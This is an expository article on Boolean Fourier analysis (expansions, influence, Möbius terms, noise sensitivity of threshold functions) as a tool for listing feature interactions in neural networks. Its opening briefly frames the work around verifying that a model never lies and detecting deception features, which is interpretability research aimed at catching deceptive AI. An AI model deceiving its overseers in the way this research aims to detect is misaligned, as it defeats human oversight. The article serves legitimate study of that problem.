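# Listing the interactions in a function: Boolean Fourier analysis, juntas and low-degree concentration

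## Writing a function of on/off inputs as a sum of interactions

Boolean Fourier analysis is the study of functions whose inputs are each on or off. Its main tool is a way of writing any such function as a sum of simple pieces, one for each subset of the inputs. Mathematicians and computer scientists use it to study digital circuits, voting rules and problems in machine learning. According to O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014), Muller seems to have been the first to use the method, in 1954, while classifying functions of four bits. Theoretical computer scientists later lost interest, until a 1988 paper by Kahn, Kalai and Linial revived it.

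The same tool is relevant to interpreting neural networks. Suppose a team has broken a network into parts it understands, called features, such as directions inside the network that each respond to one recognisable concept. The team wants a complete list of how the features combine to produce the network's output.

The wish for completeness comes from AI safety, because tests on examples can show that a model misbehaves but not that it never will. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published on the Transformer Circuits Thread by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposed finding every feature in a network and then checking claims against all of them, the way a mathematician proves a statement for every member of a set. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gave "a model will never lie" as the kind of claim this might support, and called the idea vague and highly speculative.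 A footnote in *Toy Models of Superposition* granted that even a full list of features would fall short. A model that represents the world will also represent deception, so finding a deception feature proves little. The researchers wanted subtler claims about combinations of features, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. *Critiques of Interpretability* similarly objects that high-level behaviours often drive the risk more than single features do.

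The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. A thousand inputs have 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples, and the number of subsets of all sizes has 302 digits. A million inputs have about 500 billion pairs. Nobody can check that many combinations one by one, so listing a function's interactions is only practical if nearly all the possible combinations have no effect or almost none. The Fourier expansion defines exactly what "no effect" and "almost none" mean.

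### The Fourier expansion

Take a function f with n inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Each input is +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, and the output can be any real number. For a set S of inputs, let x^S stand for the product of the inputs in S. If S contains inputs 1 and 3, then x^S is x₁x₃. For the empty set the product is 1 by convention. Every such function equals a sum over all 2ⁿ subsets,

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x^S,

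and only one choice of the numbers f̂(S) makes the equation hold at every input. Filmus (2025), in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis*, takes this theorem as the starting point of the whole subject. The sum is the Fourier expansion of f, and f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. One term of the sum, f̂(S) · x^S, is an interaction: the part of the output that depends jointly on the inputs in S and that smaller sets cannot supply between them. Its order is the number of inputs in S, so a pair has order 2. (Single inputs count as interactions of order 1, which sounds odd but saves a lot of words.)

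An expansion always exists. For any setting a of the inputs, consider the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2, one for each i. Each factor is 1 when xᵢ equals aᵢ and 0 when it doesn't, so the product is 1 at a and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this product by f(a) and adding up the results for all 2ⁿ settings gives a total that equals f everywhere. Expanding the brackets turns that total into a sum of products of distinct inputs, each with a coefficient. The expansion is unique because matching the 2ⁿ values of f gives 2ⁿ linear equations in 2ⁿ coefficients, and these equations have a solution for every f.

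There is a quicker way to get a single coefficient:

f̂(S) = the average of f(x) · x^S over all 2ⁿ settings of the inputs.

To see why, multiply two of the products, x^S and x^T. Any input in both sets appears squared and drops out, because the square of ±1 is 1. If S and T differ, some inputs are left over, and their product is +1 as often as it is −1, so the average is zero. Averaging f(x) · x^S therefore removes every term of the expansion except the one for S, leaving f̂(S). This coefficient measures how well the output correlates with the parity of S, meaning whether the number of "off" inputs in S is even or odd.

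The average here is uniform, meaning each input is on half the time, independently of the others. Features inside real networks are off nearly all the time, so the expansion needs a correction, which comes later.

The same cancellation gives Parseval's identity:

the average of f(x)² = Σ f̂(S)².

The square f̂(S)² is the Fourier weight of S. The coefficient of the empty set is the mean of f, so the weights of all the other sets add up to the variance of f. Each interaction therefore accounts for a separate share of the variance, which is the main reason for preferring these products to others. If f only outputs +1 or −1, the total weight is 1.

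The degree of f is the order of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. The weight at level k is the total weight of all sets of order k. The weight by level is usually more informative than the degree, because a single tiny coefficient on a large set is enough to raise the degree.

O'Donnell uses −1 for "true", the reverse of the sign convention here. Swapping on and off in the inputs changes the sign of the odd-order coefficients, and swapping them in the output changes the sign of every coefficient. Neither swap changes the weights.

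### Influence

A coefficient belongs to a set, but often one wants a number for a single input. For a function with outputs ±1, the influence of input i is the probability that flipping it changes the output, when the setting of all the inputs is random. If the inputs are votes, this is the chance that one voter decides the election. For real-valued outputs the definition is

Infᵢ(f) = the average of [(f(x) − f(x with xᵢ flipped)) / 2]².

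Dividing by 2 makes the two definitions agree, because a ±1 output changes by 2 whenever it changes. Flipping xᵢ reverses the sign of every term whose set contains i and leaves the other terms unchanged. Half the difference is therefore the sum of the terms whose sets contain i, and by Parseval's theorem the influence of i is the total weight of those sets.

Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, square the difference without halving it, which makes every influence four times larger. This suits outputs of 0 and 1, where a changed decision is a change of 1. The conjecture is that every low-degree function with bounded outputs must have an input with sizeable influence. Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, states the result for outputs from 0 to 1 and for outputs from −1 to 1, and the constant in the first version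 is 32 times the constant in the second. The two versions are equivalent, because stretching the outputs from the first range to the second multiplies the variance by 4, and the bound contains the variance to the power 5/2, which gives a factor of 32. Bounds from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking which convention each one uses. Every influence from here on uses the halved difference.

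Total influence is the sum of the influences of all the inputs. A set of three inputs contributes its weight to three different influences, and in general a set S contributes |S| times, where |S| is its order. So

I(f) = Σ |S| · f̂(S)².

The left side of this identity can be measured by flipping inputs. For a ±1 function, it is the average number of inputs that could each change the output on their own. The right side adds up the orders of the interactions in the expansion, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing this sum by the variance gives the average order of the function's interactions. That average is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

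### Majority, AND and parity

The majority vote of three inputs is +1 if at least two inputs are +1, and −1 otherwise. It has eight input settings and eight coefficients.

The mean is 0, because four settings give +1 and four give −1. For a single input, say x₁, the vote agrees with x₁ in six of the eight settings and disagrees in two, so the coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. The pairs all have coefficient 0. Reversing all three votes reverses the majority but leaves x₁x₂ as it was, so the settings cancel in twos. That leaves the triple:

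| Inputs on | Settings | Majority | x₁x₂x₃ | Majority × x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Summing over the eight settings gives 1 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −4, and the average is −1/2. The full expansion is

majority = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2.

All four nonzero coefficients have weight 1/4, and the weights add up to 1, as Parseval requires. Level 1 holds 3/4 of the weight and level 3 holds 1/4. An input decides the vote exactly when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each influence is 1/2. The expansion gives the same number, since x₁ appears in its own term and in the triple, and 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Total influence is 3/2, which matches the sum of each level times its weight, 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4. A direct count also gives 3/2, because no single voter can change the result in the two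 unanimous settings and two voters can in each of the other six, for an average of 12/8.

Majority on three inputs needs the triple term because the tally (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 doesn't give the right output on its own. The tally is 3/2 when all the inputs are on and only 1/2 when two of them are, but the output has to be 1 in both cases. The triple term subtracts 1/2 in the first case and adds 1/2 in the second. So a three-way interaction can appear merely because the output is a yes/no decision that ignores the margin. The later discussion of the choice of output covers how this works for majority on many inputs.

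The AND of two inputs is +1 only when both are on:

AND = −1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₁x₂/2.

Here the constant term has a quarter of the weight, since the output is usually −1. Each input matters only when the other is on, so each has influence 1/2 and the total influence is 1.

Parity is the extreme case. The parity of three inputs is the product x₁x₂x₃, which is its own Fourier expansion. All the weight is on the set {1, 2, 3}, and flipping any one input changes the output.

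| Function | Constant | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Each influence | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| AND of two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | none | 1/2 | 1 |
| Parity of three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A function can have a short list of interactions even when those interactions involve many inputs. Parity on 100 inputs, for example, has only one nonzero interaction, which involves all 100. Someone who checked single inputs, then pairs, then triples and so on would find only zeros through order 99.

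### What "enumerable" means

Here, a function is enumerable within a given error if the sum of some list of interactions, short enough to write down, matches the function within that error. The error is the average squared difference between the function and the sum, divided by the function's variance. One minus the error is R², or faithfulness, the share of the variance that the list reproduces.

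Suppose the list of sets is fixed and we want the best number for each set. By Parseval, the squared error is the sum of the squared gaps between the chosen numbers and the true coefficients for sets on the list, plus the total weight of the sets off the list. The choice of numbers affects only the first part, and using the Fourier coefficients makes it zero, so the smallest possible error is the weight left off the list. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) proves this for the list of all sets up to a given order, and the same argument works for any list. For the majority of three, dropping the triple leaves the tally, which is off by 1/2 at every setting. The squared error is therefore 1/4, which equals the weight of the triple, and R² is 3/4.

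Dividing the average squared error by the variance can change whether an approximation counts as good. The AND of ten inputs, for example, is +1 at one of its 1,024 settings and −1 at the rest. The constant function −1 has an average squared error of only about 0.004, so by that measure the function hardly needs a list of interactions. But the variance of this AND is also about 0.004, so the best constant has an R² of zero. Adding the ten single-input terms helps little, because all 1,023 nonconstant coefficients have the same size and those ten together explain about 1% of the variance. The relative error is close to 1 for both approximations, which reflects their failure to capture the one setting where the function is +1.

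There's no sharp threshold for "short enough to write down". A person can read a few hundred entries, or perhaps a few thousand with patience. A computer can store all 166,667,501 sets of order three or less on a thousand inputs, but nobody could inspect them. Low order alone does little to guarantee a short list. Each set of order above d contributes more than d times its weight to the total influence I(f), so the weight above order d is at most I(f)/d. Suppose a network makes a yes/no decision on a thousand inputs, and on average there are two inputs that would each change the decision if flipped. Then at most a tenth of the weight lies above order 20, but there are more than 10⁴¹ sets of order 20 alone. A useful list therefore also has to be sparse, with nearly all of the coefficients close to zero.

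### Turning a network into a function on bits

A language model takes text as input, so the expansion doesn't apply to it directly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) creates on/off inputs by masking words in a single piece of text. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, each of the six words is a switch, and turning a word off replaces it with a blank marker. The six switches have 64 settings, and the model scores the sentence that each setting produces. The score is therefore a function of six bits and has a Fourier expansion.

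The output has to be a number. When the model classifies reviews as positive or negative, Kang and colleagues use its raw score for "positive". When the model writes text, they measure how likely it is to produce its original answer after seeing the masked prompt. In the review sentence, masking "never" changes the classification from positive to negative. Methods that score each word separately therefore assign positive sentiment to "never". They also assign it to "fails", which is wrong. The positive meaning comes from the two words together, and an expansion can include a term for the pair.

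Larger sets can matter too. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the trolley problem with one clearly right answer, which GPT-4o mini gave only 8% of the time. A standard word-by-word method attributed the failures to the word "trolley", yet replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" barely helped. The interaction method identified a joint effect of four words, which were two occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms nearly eliminated the failures. This is better evidence than more masking would have been, because replacing words with synonyms is a separate intervention from masking them.

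The switches can also represent things other than words. Kang and colleagues also mask whole documents and patches of an image. Butler and colleagues apply the same idea to training data, where "off" means training the model without certain examples, and to attention heads, model components that move information between positions in the text. Masking attention heads comes closest to the original task of listing how a network's internal parts combine.

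Once the inputs can be switched on and off, we can measure how faithful a list of interactions is to the model. Kang and colleagues draw 10,000 fresh random masks for each text, run the model on them, and compare its scores with those the list predicts. Their method handles about 1,000 inputs, up from about 20 for earlier interaction scores, using a search algorithm discussed further under recovery.

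A uniformly random mask removes about half the words, so a high R² on a thousand-word passage means that the list predicts the model's behaviour on texts with about five hundred words missing. People rarely give a model such texts. The function also belongs to one passage. A different review has different words, and so different switches and a different expansion, and even a perfect list for the first review supports no definite conclusions about the second. Even for a single passage, switches for words and switches for whole sentences give two different functions, and two words that are separate inputs in the first can form a single input in the second.

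## Choosing the inputs: how the order of an interaction depends on the variables

Replacing word switches with sentence switches gives a different function, because it rules out most of the settings. But the order of an interaction can change even when the new variables describe exactly the same settings as the old ones. For example, the parity of n inputs is a single interaction of order n. Let yᵢ = x₁x₂⋯xᵢ be the parity of the first i inputs. These new variables are also ±1, and the old inputs can be recovered from them, since x₁ = y₁ and xᵢ = yᵢ₋₁yᵢ for i > 1. In the new variables, the parity of all n inputs is yₙ, which has order 1, but x₂, which used to have order 1, becomes y₁y₂, which has order 2.

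A claim like "this network has no interactions above order 3" is therefore incomplete until it names the variables.

### Recoding the inputs

The recoding above makes new variables by multiplying old ones, and it is reversible. It is an invertible linear map over bits, because multiplying ±1 values amounts to adding 0s and 1s modulo 2. Any such map turns each product x^S into a single, distinct product of the new variables, and each coefficient moves with its product and keeps its value. Tsang, Wong and colleagues (2013) state in *Fourier sparsity, spectral norm, and the Log-rank conjecture* that if L is the map and a string s of 0s and 1s marks the members of a set, the coefficient of f(Lx) at s is f̂((Lᵀ)⁻¹s). Sparsity therefore stays the same, but the order of any set except the empty one can change.

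The majority of three inputs is a small example. Its expansion was (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2. Keep y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, but replace the third input with y₃ = x₁x₃, which is +1 when voters 1 and 3 agree. Then

majority = (y₁ + y₂ + y₁y₃ − y₂y₃)/2.

If voters 1 and 3 agree, this equals y₁. If they disagree, it equals y₂, which is correct because voter 2 then breaks the tie. There are still four terms of size 1/2, but the degree has fallen from 3 to 2. Whether the new variables are better depends on the goal, because the best list of single variables now reaches an R² of only 1/2, down from 3/4.

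Some functions keep high-order interactions under every invertible linear map of the inputs. The AND of k inputs has nonzero coefficients on all 2^k subsets, so rearranging them still leaves one on the full set, and the order stays at k. High order can persist even in sparse functions. Tsang and colleagues cite a function of n inputs that can be computed with log₂ n + 4 questions if each question can be about the parity of any group of inputs. By their bounds, at most 256n² of its 2ⁿ coefficients are nonzero. If each question is about a single input, computing the function takes at least n/4 questions, whichever invertible linear map is applied first. Its degree after any such map must therefore grow at least as fast as the fourth root of n.

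If the recoding needn't be linear, any function that is +1 on exactly half of the settings can itself serve as one of the new variables. Its list then has a single entry, of order 1, but this doesn't make the function easier to understand, because the new variable is the function itself. A short list is useful only if people also understand the variables in it.

### Averaging over the other inputs or removing them

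There is another standard way to write a function as a sum of interactions. Let zᵢ be 1 when input i is on and 0 when it's off, and let z^S be the product of the zᵢ in S. This product is 1 if everything in S is on and 0 otherwise, so it is the AND of S. Write f(T) for the output when exactly the inputs in T are on. Then

f(z) = Σ m(S) · z^S, where m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(T), summing over all subsets T of S.

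This is the Möbius expansion. Game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend, and think of it as the extra value a coalition creates beyond what its smaller coalitions create. For a pair,

m({1,2}) = f(both on) − f(only 1 on) − f(only 2 on) + f(none on).

The Fourier coefficient of the pair is the same four-part sum, averaged over every setting of the other inputs and divided by 4 (by 2^|S| in general). The Möbius coefficient is the sum with all the other inputs off. Geneticists face the same choice when they decide whether to measure the effects of mutations from one reference genotype or average them over many.

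Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, used the Möbius expansion on the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A language model trained to judge sentiment scored the sentence at +0.98. The words "never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative term, and the pair had a strongly positive one. Masking "never" deletes every term that contains it, and the remaining terms add up to −0.96. This is more convenient than the Fourier expansion, where masking a word reverses the signs of the terms that contain it but keeps them in the sum.

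A function with few terms in one expansion can have many in the other. With outputs 1 and 0, the AND of k inputs is a single Möbius term, z₁z₂⋯z_k. Substituting (1 + xᵢ)/2 for each zᵢ and multiplying out gives its Fourier expansion, which has 2^k terms, each with coefficient 1/2^k. In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) give this increase in the number of terms as their reason for avoiding the Fourier expansion on functions built from ANDs.

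Parity is the reverse case. Let the output be 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The Fourier expansion has one interaction besides the constant. The Möbius expansion has 2^k − 1 terms, one for each nonempty set, with coefficients (−2)^(|S|−1). For three inputs it is

z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 2z₁z₂ − 2z₁z₃ − 2z₂z₃ + 4z₁z₂z₃.

With ten inputs there are 1,023 terms, and the largest has size 512, although the output stays between 0 and 1. The terms nearly cancel, so one can't safely drop any of them. Dropping the triple from the three-input formula leaves an error of 4 at one of the eight settings. The average squared error is then 2 and the variance is 1/4, which gives an R² of −7, compared with zero for always predicting the mean.

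Parseval's identity rules this out for the Fourier expansion, but it has no counterpart for the Möbius expansion. AND products overlap, since z₁z₂ can only be 1 when z₁ is, so the squares of Möbius coefficients don't add up to anything useful. A conversion formula makes the relationship exact:

m(S) = 2^|S| · Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) f̂(T), summing over all sets T that contain S.

Kang and colleagues list this formula in the *SPEX* paper with different signs because they code on and off the other way round. Each Möbius coefficient combines Fourier coefficients from all the larger sets and magnifies them. It also magnifies errors. A Möbius coefficient of order 10 adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent noise in each output becomes 32 times larger in the coefficient. The output with everything removed enters all 2ⁿ coefficients at full size, which is awkward when that output comes from a text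 made only of blank markers. According to Kang and colleagues, an earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius terms directly failed in practice because of amplified noise. They recover the Fourier terms first and convert them to ANDs afterwards if needed.

### What to switch off in a network, and what to put in its place

Words are the easiest inputs to explain, but they reveal little about a network's internal parts. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) instead used attention heads from a few layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the inputs, turning each head off by setting its output to zero. This gave a function from sets of heads to the model's accuracy on history questions.

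The variables can also be individual neurons. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) recorded whether each neuron in a layer was on or off. Real data produce only some of the possible on/off patterns, and they set the function to zero on the rest. They illustrate the problem this causes with an example that has five variables and only four patterns that occur. In those patterns, the output equals x₃, x₄ and x₁x₂, and x₅ never changes. One variable would predict the output perfectly, yet the expansion has eight nonzero coefficients, all equal to 1/8, on {3}, {4}, {1,2}, {1,2,3,4} and the same four sets with 5 added. The interaction of order 5 comes from the duplication among the variables and the 28 settings filled with zeros. Their search algorithm therefore rejects a variable if the variables already in the set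 can predict it.

Researchers also train networks called sparse autoencoders to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few active features. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, point out that a plain sum leaves two ways to represent "Starbucks". The autoencoder can have a separate Starbucks feature, or it can activate "star" and "coffee" together, in which case nothing separates the company from a text that happens to mention both. They add terms for products of two and three features, so that Starbucks can be a pair. The same concept has order 1 with one dictionary and order 2 with the other. A dictionary full of compound features will give a short list of interactions, but someone still has to explain each compound. (Whether such interactions turn up in practice is a matter for the later section on trained networks.)

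Whatever the switches are, "off" needs a definition. Common choices are zero, the average value over the data, and a value resampled from another example. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, worked out what a bad choice does to the Möbius expansion. Their example is the function w(p − 2)(q − 3), evaluated at p = 3 and q = 4, where it equals w. If "off" means p = 2 and q = 3, turning off either input makes the function zero, and the expansion is a single pair with coefficient w. If "off" means p = 1 and q = 1, the expansion has four terms:

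| Set | Off at p = 2, q = 3 | Off at p = 1, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 2w |
| p | 0 | −4w |
| q | 0 | −3w |
| p and q | w | 6w |

In general, m wrong replacement values can split one interaction into up to 2^m interactions. The error carries over to scores for single inputs, such as the popular Shapley value, which divides each Möbius term equally among its members. It credits p and q with w/2 each under the first replacement values, but credits p with −w and q with 0 under the second.

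Ren and colleagues conclude that the best replacement values are those that give the simplest expansion. They compared several methods by how much of the original interactions survived removal and how much new interaction appeared, with lower scores being better:

| Replacement for a removed pixel | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
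| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values drawn to fit the remaining pixels | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned values did best on both digits and photographs, as expected, because the method searches for values that do well by this standard. Among the standard choices, average values were the best on digits and the worst on photographs, so none of the standard choices is reliably good.

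The best choice of replacement values also depends on which expansion is supposed to be simple. In the example with p and q, the values that give one Möbius term give four Fourier terms of size w/4. The "wrong" values give only two Fourier terms, −w/2 on p and 3w/2 on the pair. Ren and colleagues' rule finds the values that best suit a description in ANDs, but those values are not correct for every purpose.

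### How order grows with depth

Even with sensible switches and replacement values, the order of an interaction depends on how far back in the network the inputs lie. The cleanest case is a bilinear layer, which computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, write the layer as (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where W and V are matrices of weights and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. For one output with weights w and v, the coefficient of the pair xᵢxⱼ is wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ. With ±1 inputs, for example,

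(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₃) = 3 + 6x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₃.

The 3 comes from x₁², which is always 1. No interaction above order 2 can appear, and one can read the complete list from the weights without running the network.

A second bilinear layer multiplies sums of pairs, so it can produce sets of four. A third can produce sets of eight. After L layers, the degree in the first layer's inputs can reach 2^L, or 1,024 for ten layers, up to the number of inputs. The degree can be lower because products can overlap, as when x₁x₂ times x₁x₃ gives x₂x₃. A three-layer network can reach the limit by multiplying eight inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, then the last two together. This computes the parity of the eight inputs, which has order 8 in those inputs, although each multiplication has order 2 in the inputs to its own layer.

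Listing interactions one layer at a time thus keeps the order low. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) proposes chaining such descriptions to take apart a deep network made only of bilinear layers. The chain is exact, but to answer a question about the whole network, such as whether any combination of first-layer inputs produces a given output, we have to multiply the layers out again, which brings back the high-order interactions.

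Within one layer, a change of variables can remove the interactions altogether. Pearce and colleagues pick an output, collect its pair coefficients in a symmetric matrix Q and compute the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of Q with their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. The output is then

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …,

with no products between different eigenvectors. Each new variable vᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the old inputs. In one test, a network had to answer "true" when an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. An image of this type has 784 pixels and so more than 300,000 pairs of pixels, yet the analysis found one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. For ordinary digit recognition, keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit cost about 0.01% in accuracy.

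The new variables are real numbers, so the Boolean theorems no longer apply to them directly, and each output has its own set of eigenvectors. Most current language models don't use bilinear layers. They typically apply a nonlinear function to one of the two sums before multiplying, which can create interactions of many orders in a single step. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers performed as well as the usual kind given equal training time and slightly worse given equal data, so a developer who wanted exact lists of pairs would lose fairly little performance by this measure.

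### Comparing sets of variables

A poor choice of variables usually produces many small high-order terms, often in a regular pattern. If all the subsets of a group of variables have Fourier coefficients of the same size, the group is probably acting as an AND, and one Möbius term may replace them all. Möbius coefficients that double in size and change sign with each increase in order suggest a parity. If the coefficients stay the same when one variable is swapped for another, the two variables may be copies.

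A more systematic check is to plot R² against the number of terms for each candidate. Kang and colleagues did this in *Learning to Understand* for three models with about 20 inputs each, few enough to compute all of the roughly one million coefficients. A few thousand Möbius terms brought R² close to 1 in every case. On tumour diagnosis and on sentiment with words as inputs, lists with interactions did much better than equally long lists of single inputs. On multiple-choice questions with sentences as inputs, the difference was small. Kang and colleagues think this is probably because one sentence usually contains the whole answer. Words within that sentence may well interact, but treating the sentence as one input turns them on and off together, so their interaction counts as order 1.

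The comparison is fair only if both lists are tested on the same outputs. Word masks and sentence masks produce different texts, so an R² of 0.9 on one does not show how well a list fits the other. Removing a sentence is the same as removing all its words, so both lists can be tested on sentence masks, though a word list fitted to random word masks may predict those outputs badly. Replacement values also need care, because a value that makes the output nearly constant will give a very short list and hide the behaviour one wanted to explain. Sometimes it is simpler to change the output than the inputs, because high-order terms can come from turning a graded score into a yes/no decision, as the triple does in the majority of three.

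## Choosing the output: a score or a decision

Many networks end by turning a graded score into a decision. A filter might score how suspicious a message looks and block it if the score is above a cutoff. The score and the decision are functions of the same bits, but their expansions can differ greatly. The tally of 101 votes, x₁ + … + x₁₀₁, has 101 terms, all of order 1. Its sign, the majority, has a nonzero coefficient on every subset of odd size, which is half of all subsets.

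### How majority spreads its weight

One way to measure how much weight majority has at each order is to add noise. Take a random setting x, and flip each input independently with probability δ to get a second setting y. The average of xᵢyᵢ is then ρ = 1 − 2δ, so a product of k inputs keeps a fraction ρᵏ of its correlation, and

the average of f(x)f(y) = Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S)².

For majority there is a second way to compute this average. When n is large, the tallies of x and y, each divided by √n, behave like two normal variables with correlation ρ. Bun (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem and Majority*, works out how often their signs differ. Picture two arrows in the plane at an angle θ whose cosine is ρ, and a third arrow pointing in a random direction. The two normal variables have the signs of the third arrow's projections onto the first two, and these signs differ for a fraction θ/π of directions.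 The average of f(x)f(y) therefore approaches

1 − (2/π) arccos ρ = (2/π) arcsin ρ = (2/π)(ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + 5ρ⁷/112 + …).

Both formulas are power series in ρ, so the coefficient of ρᵏ is majority's weight at order k. Even orders have no weight, for the same reason that pairs had none in the majority of three.

| Order | Weight, many inputs | Sets of this order, 101 inputs | Size of each coefficient, 101 inputs |
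|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.637 | 101 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 166,650 | 0.00080 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 79,208,745 | 0.000025 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 17,199,613,200 | 0.0000013 |

With 101 inputs, the single votes give an R² of 0.64. Adding all the triples and all the sets of five raises it to 0.80 but requires 79 million more terms. Picking only the largest terms doesn't help, because by symmetry all sets of the same order have the same coefficient.

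The weight at higher orders doesn't fall quickly either. *Linear Sketching over F₂* (2016) gives the weight at odd order k as about (2/π)^(3/2) · k^(−3/2), or 0.51/k^1.5, so the total weight at odd orders above k is about 0.51/√k. In a large electorate, reaching an R² of 0.9 therefore requires every odd order up to 25, and reaching 0.99 requires those up to about 2,600. With 1,001 voters, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁹ sets of order 25 alone.

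### Linear thresholds and noise

Majority is a linear threshold function, meaning the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. Every linear threshold function has at least half its weight on orders 0 and 1. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio date this result to 1994 in *A Robust Khintchine Inequality, and Algorithms for Computing Optimal Constants*. They also report a conjecture by Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm that the true minimum is 2/π, the share for a large majority vote. These shares include the constant term, so they don't guarantee an R² of a half. For example, the AND of ten inputs is also a linear threshold function, but single inputs explained only about 1% of its variance.

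For the tail, the useful quantity is noise sensitivity, the probability that f(x) and f(y) differ when y is the noisy copy of x. From the formula above, for outputs ±1,

NS_δ(f) = ½ Σ (1 − (1 − 2δ)^|S|) · f̂(S)².

Peres's theorem states that every linear threshold function has noise sensitivity at most a constant times √δ. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives this bound for any nonzero weights and any cutoff. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, which is surprising because noise flips more inputs when there are more of them.

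The proof first bounds total influence. Raising one input always moves a linear score in the same direction, so the input's influence equals the absolute value of its degree-1 Fourier coefficient. Total influence is therefore the average of f(x) · (±x₁ ± … ± xₙ), with the signs chosen to match the weights. This is at most the average absolute value of the signed sum, which is about √(2n/π), or 0.8√n, and majority reaches that maximum.

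Let δ = 1/m. Starting from a random setting, we assign each input independently and at random to one of m groups, and give each group a switch that flips all its inputs. Throwing a random switch then flips each input independently with probability 1/m, as the noise does. As a function of the m switches, the decision is still the sign of a linear score, so its total influence is at most about 0.8√m. Throwing a random switch therefore changes the decision with probability at most about 0.8/√m = 0.8√δ.

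With δ = 1/k, every set of order k or more has a factor of at least 1 − e⁻², or 0.865, in the formula for noise sensitivity. The tail, which is the total weight on those sets, is therefore at most 2/0.865 = 2.31 times the noise sensitivity. *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) quotes learning bounds with the same constant, rounded up to 2.32. For a linear threshold function, the tail is at most about 1.85/√k. Majority's own tail is 0.51/√k, so the bound has the right rate, but its constant is between three and four times majority's.

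### Scores that contain interactions

A network's score will often have interactions of its own. A polynomial threshold function of degree d is the sign of a score whose interactions have order at most d. In 1994 Gotsman and Linial conjectured which of these functions has the largest total influence. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) describes their candidate and proves the first nontrivial upper bounds on total influence for these functions. The candidate depends only on how many inputs are on, and it changes sign d times as that number passes through the middle of its range. Each sign change adds about as much influence as a majority vote has, so the total is near 0.8d√n when d is small.

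Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, came close to this for fixed d, with √n multiplied by a power of log n. Chapman then showed in 2018 that the candidate isn't always the maximum, so the exact conjecture is false. That left the version people mostly wanted, an upper bound of some constant times d√n. OpenAI released a proof of it in October 2026, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the release, attributes the papers to an unreleased internal model. Chang, Slote and colleagues (2026), in *Estimates for the Boolean Surface Area of Polynomial Threshold Functions*, state the result with its constant:

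I(f) ≤ 8d√n.

The constant 8 is about ten times what Gotsman and Linial's candidate needs, and the difference matters at realistic sizes. Total influence can never exceed n, so with a thousand inputs the bound rules nothing out once d reaches 4. With a million inputs, the bound is 8,000d. If someone flipped inputs and measured a total influence of 20,000, they could conclude that the decision doesn't come from a score of order 1 or 2.

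Peres's grouping argument carries over, because a polynomial of degree d in the inputs has degree at most d in the switches. The noise sensitivity is then at most 8d√δ, as Chang and colleagues note, and multiplying by 2.31 gives a tail of at most 18.5d/√k. The bound doesn't depend on n, but it is too loose to help anyone decide where to stop a list. For an evenly balanced decision and an R² of 0.9, these are the orders that suffice:

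| Basis for the estimate | Order that suffices |
|---|---|
| Majority, actual tail | 25 |
| Any linear score, Peres's argument | about 340 |
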